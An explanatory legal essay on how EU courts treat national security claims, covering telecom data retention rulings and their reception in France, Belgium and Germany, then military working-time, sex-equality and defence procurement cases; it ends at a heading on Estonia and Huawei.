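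Paragraph 101 depends on the wording of a particular law, so it does not guarantee that EU law will cover companies' security work in other fields. The EU legislature can write a broader exclusion. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou observe that the AI Act excludes national security activities whoever carries them out, and they say this contradicts the Court's case law. Paragraph 101 makes that criticism harder to defend, because the judges accepted that an earlier EU law had contained this kind of exclusion. They did not have to decide whether the Charter limits how broad such an exclusion can be.

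EU data protection law no longer uses the broad wording. The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, as the Court of Justice noted in paragraph 102. It excludes processing for criminal justice and public security only if "competent authorities" carry it out, so a company that processes data for the same purposes must still comply with the GDPR. Even before that change, the Court was again able to review transfers of passenger records. In 2017 it found parts of a draft agreement on sending them to Canada incompatible with the Charter.

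### What the state does itself

Under paragraph 103, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply to surveillance that a state carries out directly, without requiring communications providers to process any data. National law, including the constitution, and the European Convention on Human Rights govern such surveillance instead.

The paragraph still allows Directive 2016/680, the separate EU law on data processing by police and criminal justice authorities, to apply. If detectives intercept calls themselves to investigate a drug ring, EU data protection rules can therefore still cover them. An intelligence service working purely on national security has no equivalent EU law to follow, so whether EU rules apply can depend on whether the state describes the operation as security or as crime-fighting.

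Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou criticise the Court for making so much depend on who processes the data. They say public and private bodies now work too closely together for the distinction to give legal certainty. One of their examples is Pegasus, spyware that can give its operator complete access to a target's phone. An intelligence service can use it without ordering a telephone company to do anything, so the most intrusive method may fall outside EU law. Another example is Palantir, a US company whose software governments use to combine and analyse data.

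Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would make the application of EU law depend on the people whose data the state uses. A person whose messages an agency reads loses the same privacy whether the agency got them from the phone or from the operator. This is a convincing account of what data protection is for, but it is harder to reconcile with Article 4(2) TEU. Almost every intelligence operation affects somebody's data, so EU law would cover nearly all of them. The Court's approach leaves larger gaps in protection, but it keeps an area of governments' security work outside the directive.

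### When a government may have everyone's records kept

Retention laws that fell within the directive could still be lawful. To decide how much national security could justify, the judges had to say what it meant. Paragraph 135 connects it with protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself.

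The definition is broad enough to cover an attempted coup or an attack that shuts down the electricity supply, though a court would probably want evidence that the damage could be that serious. Under paragraph 99, each state defines its own essential security interests, but it has to meet the EU court's definition to get the special treatment available for national security.

The special treatment follows from paragraph 136, where the Court ranked national security above all the other aims in Article 15(1), including fighting serious crime and protecting public security. A more important aim can justify a more serious interference. The judges cited Article 4(2) TEU as a reason for the higher rank, so the article gave states more freedom under the directive even though it had not exempted their laws from it.

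Paragraphs 137 to 139 set the conditions for an order to retain everyone's traffic and location data:

1. There must be solid grounds for believing that the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
2. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat continues, but each order must have a foreseeable end, and retention must not become systematic.
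3. The law must contain strict safeguards against abuse of the data.
4. A court, or an independent body with the power to make binding decisions, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the other conditions.

Normally a retention law must require an objective link between the data retained and the law's aim, for example that the records come from an area where attacks have occurred. A government cannot show such a link for each person when an order covers everyone, but in paragraph 137 the judges accepted that the threat itself supplies the link. This considerable concession makes the quality of the review very important, because the evidence for the threat will usually be secret and come from the services that want the order.

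The judges were stricter about sending the data on. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2020, extracts published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights), they held that a state could not make operators pass everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies, even for national security. They reasoned that this would turn the exception to confidentiality into the rule. They were also concerned about people who need confidential contacts, such as whistleblowers and those bound by professional secrecy. An agency has to justify each search of records held by the operators, but it can search its own copy without asking anyone.

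The Court of Justice of the European Union allows states to have operators collect a person's data in real time if there is a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism and a court or independent body has approved the collection. During a serious threat, it also allows states to have operators run automated analysis of all users' data.

The table shows what states may require operators to keep under the 2020 judgments and the two 2022 judgments that followed them.

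| What providers keep | For national security | For serious crime or serious threats to public security | For crime in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Yes, during a serious threat and under the conditions above | No | No |
| Traffic and location data of particular groups or places | Yes | Yes | No |
| The IP addresses from which everyone connects to the internet | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, for a limited time | No |
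| The civil identity of everyone who uses a service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing data that authorities order providers to preserve ("quick freeze") | Yes | Yes | No |

### A year of call records, obtained in two ways

Suppose a government has credible intelligence that a group is planning to bomb several railway stations. It does not know who belongs to the group, and it wants a year of call records for the whole country.

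A government that suspects a terrorist plot could order telephone companies to keep phone records. Because the order puts a duty on providers, the ePrivacy Directive and the Charter apply. The government needs legislation that allows such an order, and it has to show that the plot is a serious and genuine threat. A general statement that terrorists may strike one day should not be enough. A judge or independent body must be able to examine the evidence and end the order if the evidence is too weak.

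The judges in 2020 set no maximum period, so a one-year order is not automatically unlawful. The government would have to explain why it needs a full year from the start. A shorter order, renewed for as long as the evidence supports it, would be safer. The order would also take time to produce useful records, because it applies to future calls. Operators will already have deleted or anonymised many older records that they no longer need for billing, although a quick-freeze order can preserve what remains.

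Even after a year, the intelligence service would not have its own copy of the database. The companies would still hold the records, and *Privacy International* prevents the government from making them hand over all of them. The service would have to ask for particular records, such as those of a suspect and the people that suspect called, and justify its access separately.

An intelligence service might instead collect the records itself, by attaching its own equipment to a cable, copying the data about each call and storing them on its own servers. If no provider has to process anything, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, under paragraph 103. The government then does not have to prove a serious threat by the EU court's standard, and the directive does not stop the service from holding the whole database.

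The service must still comply with the national constitution and the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch*, including independent approval at the start. But the Strasbourg court does not require it to identify a particular plot first.

An intelligence service that collects everything itself, and could also copy the content of calls, is subject to fewer EU rules than a government that leaves a more limited set of records with the telephone companies. Governments therefore have some reason to build their own equipment, though technical limits weaken that incentive. A cable carries only some of a country's calls, and a service that wants complete records, including the location of every mobile phone, will usually need the operators' help.

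If the government compels that help, the directive probably applies again, because *Tele2* and *Ministerio Fiscal* treated giving access to data as processing by the operator. It is less certain whether the directive applies if the company only has to let the service into a building and does nothing more. The company itself may then not process any data, and paragraph 103 does not settle the point.

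### Why serious crime does not count as national security

Because national security ranked above other aims, governments had a reason to move those aims into that category. Police may need call records to solve crimes such as murder and child abuse. Two cases from 2022 tested whether the most serious crimes could justify general retention of these records, as a threat to national security could.

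In March 2015, an Irish court sentenced a man, named in the proceedings as G.D., to life imprisonment for the murder of a woman. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms that EU law precludes the general and indiscriminate retention* (2022) explains that on appeal he criticised the trial court for admitting traffic and location data from telephone calls as evidence. He also challenged the Irish law under which operators had kept the data, and the Irish Supreme Court referred that dispute to the Court of Justice.

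At the hearing in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) refused. A threat to national security must be genuine and at least foreseeable, so it depends on concrete circumstances at a particular time. The risk of serious crime exists everywhere and never ends. If that risk justified retaining everyone's records for the police, the retention could be permanent.

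The judges also agreed with the Advocate General that the Commission's proposal would create an intermediate category between public and national security. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou find the two hard to separate and suggest that the difference may be timing: a threat to national security is present or foreseeable, while the risk to public security is general and permanent. On that view, the same criminal network could change category as its plans become more concrete.

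Governments might then try to use data retained for national security as police evidence. The Court of Justice partly prevented this by holding that lawful retention for national security has no bearing on whether retention for serious crime is lawful. Denmark argued that once operators had the data, the authorities should at least be able to consult the data about serious crimes. The judges rejected that argument too. Otherwise, whether a murder was solved could depend on whether the country faced a terrorist threat at the time, and the ranking of aims would lose much of its effect.

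The ruling left the police several other tools. States may require operators to keep the data of people under investigation, or of everyone who uses a phone in places such as airports, stations and areas with a high rate of serious crime. The authorities do not need to know that somebody is planning a crime there. They can also order operators to preserve data they already hold, including data about a victim and the people around the victim.

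Ireland and France argued that only general retention is effective against serious crime. The judges replied that investigations do not depend on one method, and that the difficulty of defining targeted retention does not justify retaining everyone's data. Kelly writes in *GD judgment and privacy rights*, published by the Law Society of Ireland, that the Court's alternatives "fail to offer a real rule-of-law-based approach". These alternatives may not help if a stranger kills someone in a quiet village, because nobody will have had a reason to keep the killer's earlier location data, and a freeze can save only what the operator still has.

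Geographical retention may also be less targeted than it sounds. A state could list every station, airport, motorway toll area and high-crime district, and a large part of the population would pass through at least one of them each week. The Court of Justice requires objective criteria and bars states from bringing back general retention this way, but it gives no figure for how much of a country such measures may cover.

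*SpaceNet*, decided in September 2022, concerned a narrower German law that required providers to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. The law did not cover email, the content of communications or the websites people visited. Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden argued again that the directive did not apply, because national security was one of the law's aims. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in a single paragraph, citing *La Quadrature du Net*.

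The court ruled against Germany's law despite its shorter retention periods. Ten weeks of call records and four weeks of location data can still show where people live, whom they meet and what they do each day. Only 1,300 organisations were exempt from retention, according to the German government, so providers stored the records of doctors, lawyers and journalists along with everyone else's. Strict rules on access could not justify the storage, because the judges treated it as a separate interference that needs its own justification. The Commission repeated its argument about particularly serious crime, and the court rejected it again.

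The Court of Justice has since relaxed one part of these rules. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the full court considered a French scheme for identifying people who share copyrighted files online. It accepted that providers may keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime in general, if they store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. This concession extends to offences far removed from national security, such as copyright infringement, but it covers only IP addresses. The court's ban on keeping everyone's call and location records to fight crime still stands.

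## How national courts and governments responded to the 2020 rulings

In 2020 the Court of Justice explained when a state may order general and indiscriminate data retention, but the French and Belgian courts that had referred the questions still had to decide what would happen to their national laws. They ruled one day apart in April 2021 and reached very different results. By then, governments were also trying to change the EU legislation.

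### Who should judge a threat

Governments had lost on the law, but they still had a serious argument about who should decide. Parliament and voters blame the interior minister after an attack, and they cannot remove a judge in Luxembourg. The minister also sees intelligence that judges do not, such as informants' reports, warnings from foreign services and accounts of plots that the police stopped before the public heard of them. A court has to estimate the danger from the part of this that the services release, often years later. Keeping unneeded records is also easier to correct than erasing needed ones, because a state can delete records later, but once operators have erased them, nobody can find out whom an attacker called in the months before an attack.

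In its *French Data Network* judgment, the Conseil d'État (2021), France's highest administrative court, gave this argument a constitutional basis. It cited Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which says that guaranteeing rights requires a public force. On this view, people need security to have rights at all, so a court that weakens security to protect privacy may protect neither.

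The point about information is weaker than the point about accountability. The services that hold the secret evidence usually also want the power, and a minister who fears blame for an attack has good reason to ask for more than necessary. The 2020 judgments also leave the assessment of the threat to a national court or independent body, which can examine secret files. The point about accountability has a limit too, because voters cannot judge a programme they know nothing about.

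### What France asked its judges to do

In *French Data Network*, digital rights groups and the telephone companies Free and Free Mobile challenged France's rules requiring data to be retained for one year for both police and intelligence purposes.

The French government asked the Conseil d'État not to apply the Court of Justice's answer at all, a request no French court had faced before. It argued that the Court of Justice had "manifestly disregarded" the limits of the EU's powers by encroaching on powers that Article 4(2) TEU leaves to the Member States (pleadings quoted in Ziller, 2021, *The Conseil d'Etat refuses to follow the Pied Piper of Karlsruhe*). This is an *ultra vires* argument, meaning a claim that a body has acted beyond its powers. Ziller suspects that it came from the German Federal Constitutional Court, which had refused in May 2020 to follow a Court of Justice ruling on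 the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

The Conseil d'État refused, in one paragraph, to check whether the Court of Justice had respected the division of powers. It held that an administrative judge has no authority to do so and cannot deprive the Court's judgments of their binding force. Ziller reads this as implicitly accepting that only the Court of Justice can interpret the treaty authoritatively.

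The government had more success with its other argument, which relied on the French Constitution. The judges held that the Constitution remains at the top of the French legal order. They also held that a French judge must set aside an EU rule, as far as necessary, if the rule would leave a constitutional requirement without effective guarantees and EU law does not give that requirement equivalent protection. They then found that EU law gave no equivalent protection to the constitutional aims of safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, preventing disorder, fighting terrorism and finding offenders.

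This gave the Conseil d'État a way to disregard the 2020 judgment without accusing the Court of Justice of exceeding its powers. The Conseil did not use it, because it found that France could comply with EU law and still keep nearly all the records.

### A threat assessment that France renews every year

The judges first considered whether France faced the kind of threat that justifies keeping everyone's data. They had requested evidence from the parties and held an oral session on 22 March 2021. They counted six completed terrorist attacks in France in 2020, which killed seven people and injured eleven, and two attacks already foiled in 2021. They also cited espionage, foreign interference and the growing activity of extremist groups, and concluded that the threat was serious and present.

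Some of this goes beyond the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. The French judges measured the threat against all the "fundamental interests" in the country's internal security code, which include major economic, industrial and scientific interests. They also mentioned attempts to poach experts from French companies. It is hard to see how losing engineers to a foreign rival could justify storing a whole population's location data. However, the terrorist attacks alone could probably have supported the finding.

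The existing rules still failed one test because they required operators to retain data indefinitely without requiring anyone to check whether the threat continued. The judges gave the government six months to require a review at least once a year, and operators had to keep storing the data in the meantime.

They also found the oversight of the intelligence services' access too weak. An independent commission, the CNCTR, gave an opinion before each authorisation, but the prime minister could ignore it. According to the Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021), no prime minister had ever overruled the commission's advice against access to these data, but the law still had to change. The government was already preparing an intelligence bill, and on 12 May it issued a correction to take account of the judgment (Simon, *Des données juridiques complexes sur la conservation des données numériques*,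 2021).

The law that followed in July 2021 lets the prime minister order general retention by decree for up to a year and renew the order while the threat lasts. The prime minister issued the first decree, *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021*, six months after the judgment, and the next, *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022*, as the first was about to expire.

Free, Free Mobile and two individuals challenged the 2022 order and lost. The Conseil d'État (2023) held that the government does not need a new or more intense threat to renew retention if a serious threat still exists. It reviewed the government's assessment fully, not just for obvious errors, and cited eight completed attacks since 2020, ten foiled plots, the war in Ukraine and cyberattacks. If attacks are counted the same way in both judgments, six of those eight happened in 2020, so completed attacks had become much rarer,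 but this did not change the result.

The Court of Justice had expressly allowed renewals, so the French judges could defend each order on its own. But the Court had also said that retention must not become systematic, which is hard to reconcile with an order that the government replaces every October. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) describes retention for national security as *de facto* permanent in both France and Denmark.

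### How the police kept their access

The Conseil d'État ruled that the government could no longer order general data retention for ordinary policing, except for less sensitive data such as names, payment details and IP addresses. The Court of Justice had suggested targeted retention instead, but the French judges considered it unworkable.

Some of the obstacles to targeting were technical. The operators' federation explained that radio waves do not stop at district boundaries and that traffic data do not show what category of person a user belongs to. The judges also doubted that targeting would help much, because the police could not have singled out in advance a first-time offender or someone who used a prepaid card for a week and threw it away. Treating people as dangerous because of where they live would also breach the constitutional principle of equality.

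The state could not require operators to store records for investigating serious crime, but the Conseil d'État considered that quick-freeze orders could cover records that operators held only because of the national security order. After a serious crime, the police could therefore have a suspect's records frozen and then consult them.

This part of the judgment drew the strongest criticism. A commentary on the website about:intel accused the court of "disingenuously misinterpreting" the 2020 ruling so that the police and intelligence services could carry on as before. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, described the result as a "security Frexit" in *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*. Ziller viewed the judgment more favourably, as a compromise between the applicants' position and the needs of counter-terrorism, though he left open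 whether the judges should have sent further questions to the EU Court of Justice.

The quick-freeze solution became much harder to defend in 2022, when the Court of Justice refused to let the police use data retained for national security to investigate serious crimes. Quick-freeze gives the police that same data, with the added step of freezing the records first.

The constitutional conflict remains unresolved. The Conseil d'État found EU law compatible with the French Constitution only "as long as" a serious threat justified general retention. If the threat receded, operators would no longer hold the records that police rely on, and a future government could ask the court to set the EU rules aside.

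### Belgium's annulment and its replacement law

The Belgian Constitutional Court ruled on 22 April 2021, the day after the French ruling, and annulled the data retention rules in Belgium's 2016 law. It understood the Court of Justice to require that retention become the exception rather than the rule. It refused the government's request to leave the law in force temporarily, because the Court of Justice had told it in 2020 that national courts may not do this.

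Berthélémy and Lund note that Belgium had already lost an earlier data retention law after the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment. Its parliament passed a third law in July 2022. Wery (2022) predicted in *La Belgique tient-elle (enfin) sa loi sur la conservation des données* that this law too would be challenged in court because of its provisions on serious crime and threats to public security.

The new law uses the targeted retention that the Conseil d'État had called unworkable. Among other places, it covers judicial districts that record at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants. Berthélémy and Lund say the law's criteria cover almost the whole country, and they call the retention "targeted" in name only. If they are right, Belgium and France store records on a similar scale, though Belgium justifies this with crime figures and France with a threat to the state.

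In 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law, including the geographical criteria. It referred questions to the Court of Justice about other provisions, which cover data that providers keep to detect fraud, misuse of their networks and security breaches. As a result, the Court of Justice has not had to decide how much of a country data retention can cover and still count as targeted.

### Germany's ruling on surveillance abroad

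The French and Belgian cases were about duties on telecommunications companies. Five months before the 2020 judgments, the German Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on surveillance carried out by an intelligence service itself. The Court of Justice later left that kind of surveillance to national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights.

On 19 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution binds German authorities wherever they act, so its guarantees of private telecommunications and press freedom also protect foreign journalists abroad from surveillance by the German state. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreigners working abroad, had challenged the law under which Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched communications between foreigners in other countries. The BND had long assumed that the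 constitution did not protect these people. The European Court of Human Rights extended similar protection to people abroad only in 2023.

The German judges accepted that a foreign intelligence service may search communications without suspecting anyone in particular, but required the law to limit the purposes and volume of these searches and to protect confidential contacts, such as those between journalists and their sources. They also required continuous, independent oversight by one body with powers similar to a court's and another that could inspect the service on its own initiative. The BND could not withhold files from these bodies merely because the files contained material from foreign partners.

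Germany had until the end of 2021 to change the law. Parliament created an Independent Control Council, which reviews the BND's surveillance measures and includes former federal judges. The council's members can see the BND's files, which is a practical answer to the complaint that judges lack access to the intelligence needed to weigh threats. But this arrangement depends on a strong national constitution, and EU law does not require other states to set up anything similar for their own foreign surveillance.

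### The attempt to rewrite the directive

Governments could also try to change the law that the Court of Justice had interpreted. In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the 2002 directive. Several Member States tried to add a new legal basis for data retention to the proposal even before the 2020 judgments, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General of Court criticises generalised mass surveillance*.

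The Council agreed its negotiating position in February 2021, four months after the judgments. Its draft excluded national security and defence activities from the regulation no matter who carried them out, including private operators acting at a public authority's request. The Council aimed this wording at the Court's distinction between the state's own activities and those of companies. Under this draft, a government could have ordered operators to keep everyone's records for national security without meeting the conditions the Court had set under the directive.

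The Council could not adopt the regulation without the European Parliament, and the two never agreed on a text. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect them to agree. The 2002 directive therefore still applies, and so do the 2020 judgments. However, the EU put an almost identical exclusion into the AI Act, as Vogiatzoglou points out.

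### Hadopi and the first relaxation for ordinary crime

While governments looked for ways around the rulings, the Court of Justice itself relaxed them in a case about France's scheme against illegal file-sharing. The scheme is known as Hadopi, after the agency that used to run it. Rights holders' organisations collect the IP addresses of people who share protected films or music, and Arcom, which now runs the scheme, asks internet providers who was using each address. Arcom sends the subscriber a warning, sends another after a repeat offence within six months, and can refer the case to a prosecutor after a further offence. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* reports that providers receive several million automated requests a year.

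The scheme did not fit the 2020 rules on IP addresses, because illegally sharing a film is rarely a serious crime. In his second opinion in the case, in September 2023, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar nevertheless proposed allowing access to a subscriber's identity where this is the only way to investigate, Agence Europe reported. EDRi's *A complete U-turn in jurisprudence* (2024) warned that adopting his proposal would severely weaken the Court's authority while Member States were increasingly defying it on data protection.

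The judges largely followed him in April 2024, on condition that providers store the addresses apart from other data. They also ruled that the agency may twice connect a subscriber's identity with the works they shared, but that a court or independent body must approve a third connection, because a list of films or books can reveal a person's politics or sexuality.

The French scheme that had led to the relaxation did not meet these conditions. On 30 April 2026, two years after the judgment, the Conseil d'État announced that the decree behind the scheme was unlawful because it let Arcom use data that providers had not stored separately and make a third connection without approval (*Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage*, 2026). Until the government changes the decree, Arcom can send only the first two warnings, and in less serious cases it must establish that the provider stored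 the data properly before asking for a name.

### The Académie Fiscale opinion

Szpunar has since proposed extending the same approach to all traffic and location data. He did so in his opinion of 3 September 2026 in *Académie Fiscale and Others*, which arose from the Belgian Constitutional Court's questions about the 2022 law. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he thinks states could require general and indiscriminate retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting crime. Operators would have to keep the categories of data in watertight separation for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about users' private lives.

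Belgium would still lose because its law covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and lets providers decide in some circumstances what to keep and for how long. Szpunar also repeated that a national court cannot keep such a law in force temporarily.

Szpunar's reasoning is partly practical. The 2020 rules allow different data to be kept for different purposes, so providers may have to maintain several overlapping stores, each with its own risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy, who works for EDRi, and Lund, of the Danish group IT-Pol, accept that the rules have become complicated, but they blame the exceptions the Court has added since 2020. They would simplify the law by restoring the earlier protection, whereas Szpunar would lower the standard. They also object that he gives weight to Member States' refusal to apply the case law, and so rewards them for resisting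 it.

Applying the Hadopi solution to location data raises another difficulty. An IP address stored on its own reveals little, so keeping it apart from other records protects the user. But the judges' reasoning in *SpaceNet* suggests that a month of one phone's locations reveals a great deal even if the operator stores nothing else with it. To satisfy Szpunar's condition, an operator might have to break up the location records themselves, which would make them much less useful to the police.

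The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026. If it follows Szpunar, governments will no longer need a threat to national security to require operators to keep everyone's call and location records, provided the operators can separate the data as strictly as he requires.

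## Armed forces, public contracts and telecom equipment: security claims outside surveillance law

The Court of Justice has applied EU employment law to soldiers since 1999, even though the armed forces are the obvious candidate for exclusion if Article 4(2) TEU places anything wholly outside EU law. In the surveillance cases, the Court could review what governments required telephone companies to do, but there is no such intermediary between a state and its army. The Court has also applied market rules to purchases that governments defended on security grounds.

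States have usually kept the military or security decision they wanted, but they have had to justify it to a judge. They have tended to lose when they exempted a whole category of people or purchases, or gave no evidence that the ordinary rules would cause harm.

### Women soldiers and conscripts

Angela Sirdar had worked as a chef in the British Army since 1983. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-273/97* (1999), the army made her redundant in February 1994 to cut costs, and she applied to transfer to the Royal Marines, again as a chef. The Marines turned her down because they did not admit women. They expected every member, including cooks, to be able to fight in a commando unit.

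In *Angela Maria Sirdar and The Army Board, Secretary of State for Defence* (1999), the European Court of Justice rejected the British government's argument that decisions about the organisation and combat effectiveness of its forces lay outside Community law, as EU law was then called. The court accepted that states organise their own armies, but held that this did not put every such decision beyond the law. The treaty already contained particular exceptions for public security, each with its own conditions, and a general exception with no conditions would have made them pointless.

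The United Kingdom still won, because the Equal Treatment Directive let states reserve a job for one sex if sex was a determining factor in doing it. The Court accepted that this could be true of a small force meant to be first into an attack.

Germany lost a similar case a few weeks later. Its law confined women in the armed forces to the medical and military-music services, and the army had rejected Tanja Kreil's application to maintain weapon electronics. In *Tanja Kreil v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, decided in January 2000, the Court held that the directive allowed exceptions for specified activities, but not for nearly every post in an army. Germany amended its constitution later that year.

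A case on conscription had a different outcome. Alexander Dory, a young German, asked for an exemption from military service because the law called up only men. He argued that the lost time put men behind women in their careers. According to a press release from the Court of Justice (2003), the judges considered such a delay an inevitable consequence of Germany's choice about military organisation, and the delay did not bring that choice within Community law.

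*Kreil* and *Dory* are harder to reconcile than the Court implied, since in both cases Germany treated men and women differently in the same army. They differ because the EU had rules on access to paid employment, including as a soldier, but none on whether a country should have conscripts. Alexander Dory argued that the employment rules should cover conscription because it affected civilian careers. Almost any military decision affects somebody's job, so accepting this argument would have left states very little freedom to organise their defence. The headnote of *Alexander Dory v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2003) nevertheless repeats that there is no general exception for public security measures. In *Sisters in Arms*, Trybus (2003) reads the three rulings together as shedding new light on the limits of Community competence for defence.

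### A Slovenian soldier's overtime

The Court of Justice of the European Union's most far-reaching ruling on military life came from a dispute about pay. B. K., a non-commissioned officer in Slovenia's army, spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty for about a year and a half from early 2014. He had to stay in the barracks the whole time, though for part of it he only had to be available. According to the *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021), the defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid him a standby allowance of 20 percent of his basic salary for the rest. He claimed overtime pay, which *The EU directive on working time and the military* (Van der Jeught, 2022) puts at 130 percent.

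The claim depended on the Working Time Directive, which sets minimum rest periods and limits the average working week to 48 hours. France and Spain intervened to argue that, under Article 4(2) TEU, the directive did not apply to soldiers at all, because working hours are part of how a state organises its forces.

In *B. K. contre Republika Slovenija (Ministrstvo za obrambo)* (2021), the Grand Chamber began with the treaty and confirmed that how a state organises its military to defend its territory or essential interests is not as such governed by EU law. It then applied the "mere fact" formula from the surveillance cases, extending it to measures that protect territorial integrity. *Dory* did not prevent this, because the EU has harmonised working time but has no rules on conscription.

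Article 4(2) affected how far the working-time directive applied to soldiers, although it did not exclude them from it. The judges held that the directive's rules may not be interpreted in a way that stops an army from carrying out its tasks, and that EU law must take account of the threats each country faces, its international responsibilities and its geopolitical position.

The Court then considered whether the directive covered B. K. He did paid work under orders, so he was a worker. The directive has the same scope as a 1989 law on health and safety at work, which does not apply where the particular features of certain public service activities, such as those in the armed forces or the police, inevitably conflict with it. The Court read this exception strictly. It excludes particular activities, so belonging to an army is not enough to exclude someone. Two related directives, on protective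 equipment and on electromagnetic fields, contain special provisions for military personnel, which would have been unnecessary if the 1989 law had already excluded soldiers.

The judges then sorted military work by what it involves:

| Activity | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Administration, maintenance, repair, health care, public order and prosecution | Yes in principle, but not during a military operation or the immediate preparation for one |
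| Initial training, including compulsory service, and operational training | No |
| Actual military operations, at home or abroad, including in peacetime | No |
| Work by highly qualified people, or on extremely sensitive tasks, that does not allow a rota | No |
| Responses to disasters, attacks and other exceptional events | No, if applying all the rules would jeopardise measures needed to protect the population |
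| Other work on which an operation depends | No, if a rota could only harm the operation |

The main reason for covering the first group is equal treatment with civilians. If a civilian mechanic in the public service has a right to rest, a soldier who repairs vehicles under similar conditions should have it too. The exclusion of training follows France's argument that soldiers must experience conditions as close as possible to real operations, including the most extreme.

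Under paragraph 84 of the judgment, only the state decides which military operations to carry out and how hard to train for them, and the Court will not review those decisions. This matters for the rest of defence. A judge can still review whether an army clerk's week is too long, but not whether a deployment that keeps other soldiers awake is necessary.

The ruling left B. K.'s own case uncertain, because the Slovenian court still had to decide which group his guard duty belonged to, and the Court of Justice thought it could turn out to be an actual military operation. If the directive applied, his hours on standby would count as working time because the barracks was not his home. But the directive does not govern pay, so Slovenia could still pay less for those hours than for active guarding.

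### France's objection

The ruling was badly received in France. CREOGN, the research centre of the French gendarmerie, quotes a description of it as a "Trafalgar coup" (a French expression for a sudden disaster) against the French army. The gendarmerie is a police force with military status, so many of its ordinary duties are the kind of work the Court kept under the directive.

In a June 2023 written answer, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Évolution de la réglementation relative au temps de travail des militaires*, the armed forces ministry argued that the treaties give the EU no power over military organisation. France had never applied the directive to its soldiers. The ministry also objected on practical grounds that the directive counts each person's hours, whereas the French army organises its activities collectively and has to be available at all times and in all places. In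 its view, training, exercises and deployment form a continuum, and soldiers under different rules for different tasks would no longer share the same conditions of service.

This objection is stronger than the exclusions in *B. K.* might suggest. An army can easily exempt an exercise from the directive, but it may not know on Monday whether Thursday's maintenance shift will become preparation for a deployment. The judges replied that a duty to be ready at short notice is compatible with normal hours until an operation is being prepared. That is probably true of a garrison with enough staff, but less obviously true of a small, heavily deployed force. The ministry also said that the directive had seriously harmed availability and cohesion in the European armies that had adopted it, but it gave no figures.

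A gendarme had asked for the 48-hour limit to apply to the departmental gendarmerie, which does local policing. In *European directive on working time*, the Conseil d'État avoided the conflict by extending the constitutional reservation from its 2021 data retention ruling to another principle, the "free disposal" of the armed forces.

The Conseil d'État did not need to use the reservation. Ministers had told it that only a "very small" part of the gendarmerie's work would qualify for the exclusions in *B. K.*, but it found that the existing rules already respected the 48-hour limit. Gendarmes, unlike B. K., live in their barracks, and the court saw no reason to count their standby duty as working time. France thus kept both its working arrangements and its constitutional objection, as it had with phone records. In 2023 it was still asking the Commission to revise the directive so that states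 could expressly exclude military personnel if they wished.

### Helicopters and passports

Governments also cite security concerns when they buy things. EU procurement law normally requires them to advertise large contracts and let companies from other Member States compete. When buying arms, a government can try to rely on the derogation in Article 346 TFEU.

*Commission v Italy* (2008) concerned Italy's long-standing practice of buying helicopters directly from Agusta, an Italian manufacturer, for services that included the fire brigade, the coastguard, the police and the Carabinieri. Italy argued that the helicopters were dual-use goods, suitable for both civilian and military tasks, and that it needed to keep information about them confidential.

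The Court held that the treaty's arms provision covers only products intended for specifically military purposes. If military use was hardly certain, Italy had to follow the ordinary procurement rules, even when the helicopters went to a military corps for civilian work. The possibility that a fire service helicopter might one day carry troops did not exempt its purchase. This matters for dual-use technology, including AI, because nearly everything an army buys from the civilian market could have some military use. Italy also cited confidentiality, but it had not explained why another manufacturer would protect the information less well than Agusta.

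*Commission v Austria* (2018) was a harder case, because passports clearly have some connection to security. For years, Austria had awarded the production of passports, identity cards, driving licences and similar documents without a tender to the former state printing office, by then a private company. Austria argued that forgers could exploit any leak, that production had to stay in one place under close supervision, and that a foreign printer might have to cooperate with its own country's intelligence services.

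The judges accepted that Austria could define its own essential security interests. But Austria had to prove that it could not protect them in a competitive tender, and it failed to do so. A tender can end with a single winner, so it does not prevent centralised production. Austria could have written secrecy duties and security checks into the contract. It could also have excluded any bidder whose home country's law prevented it from guaranteeing secrecy.

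That last point addresses Austria's most serious argument without accepting its conclusion. A government may refuse a particular printer that poses a risk, but it cannot rule out every printer except one in advance. Italy and Austria failed to avoid review, and they also lost on the purchasing method because neither could show why a less restrictive one would fail.

### Estonia and Huawei

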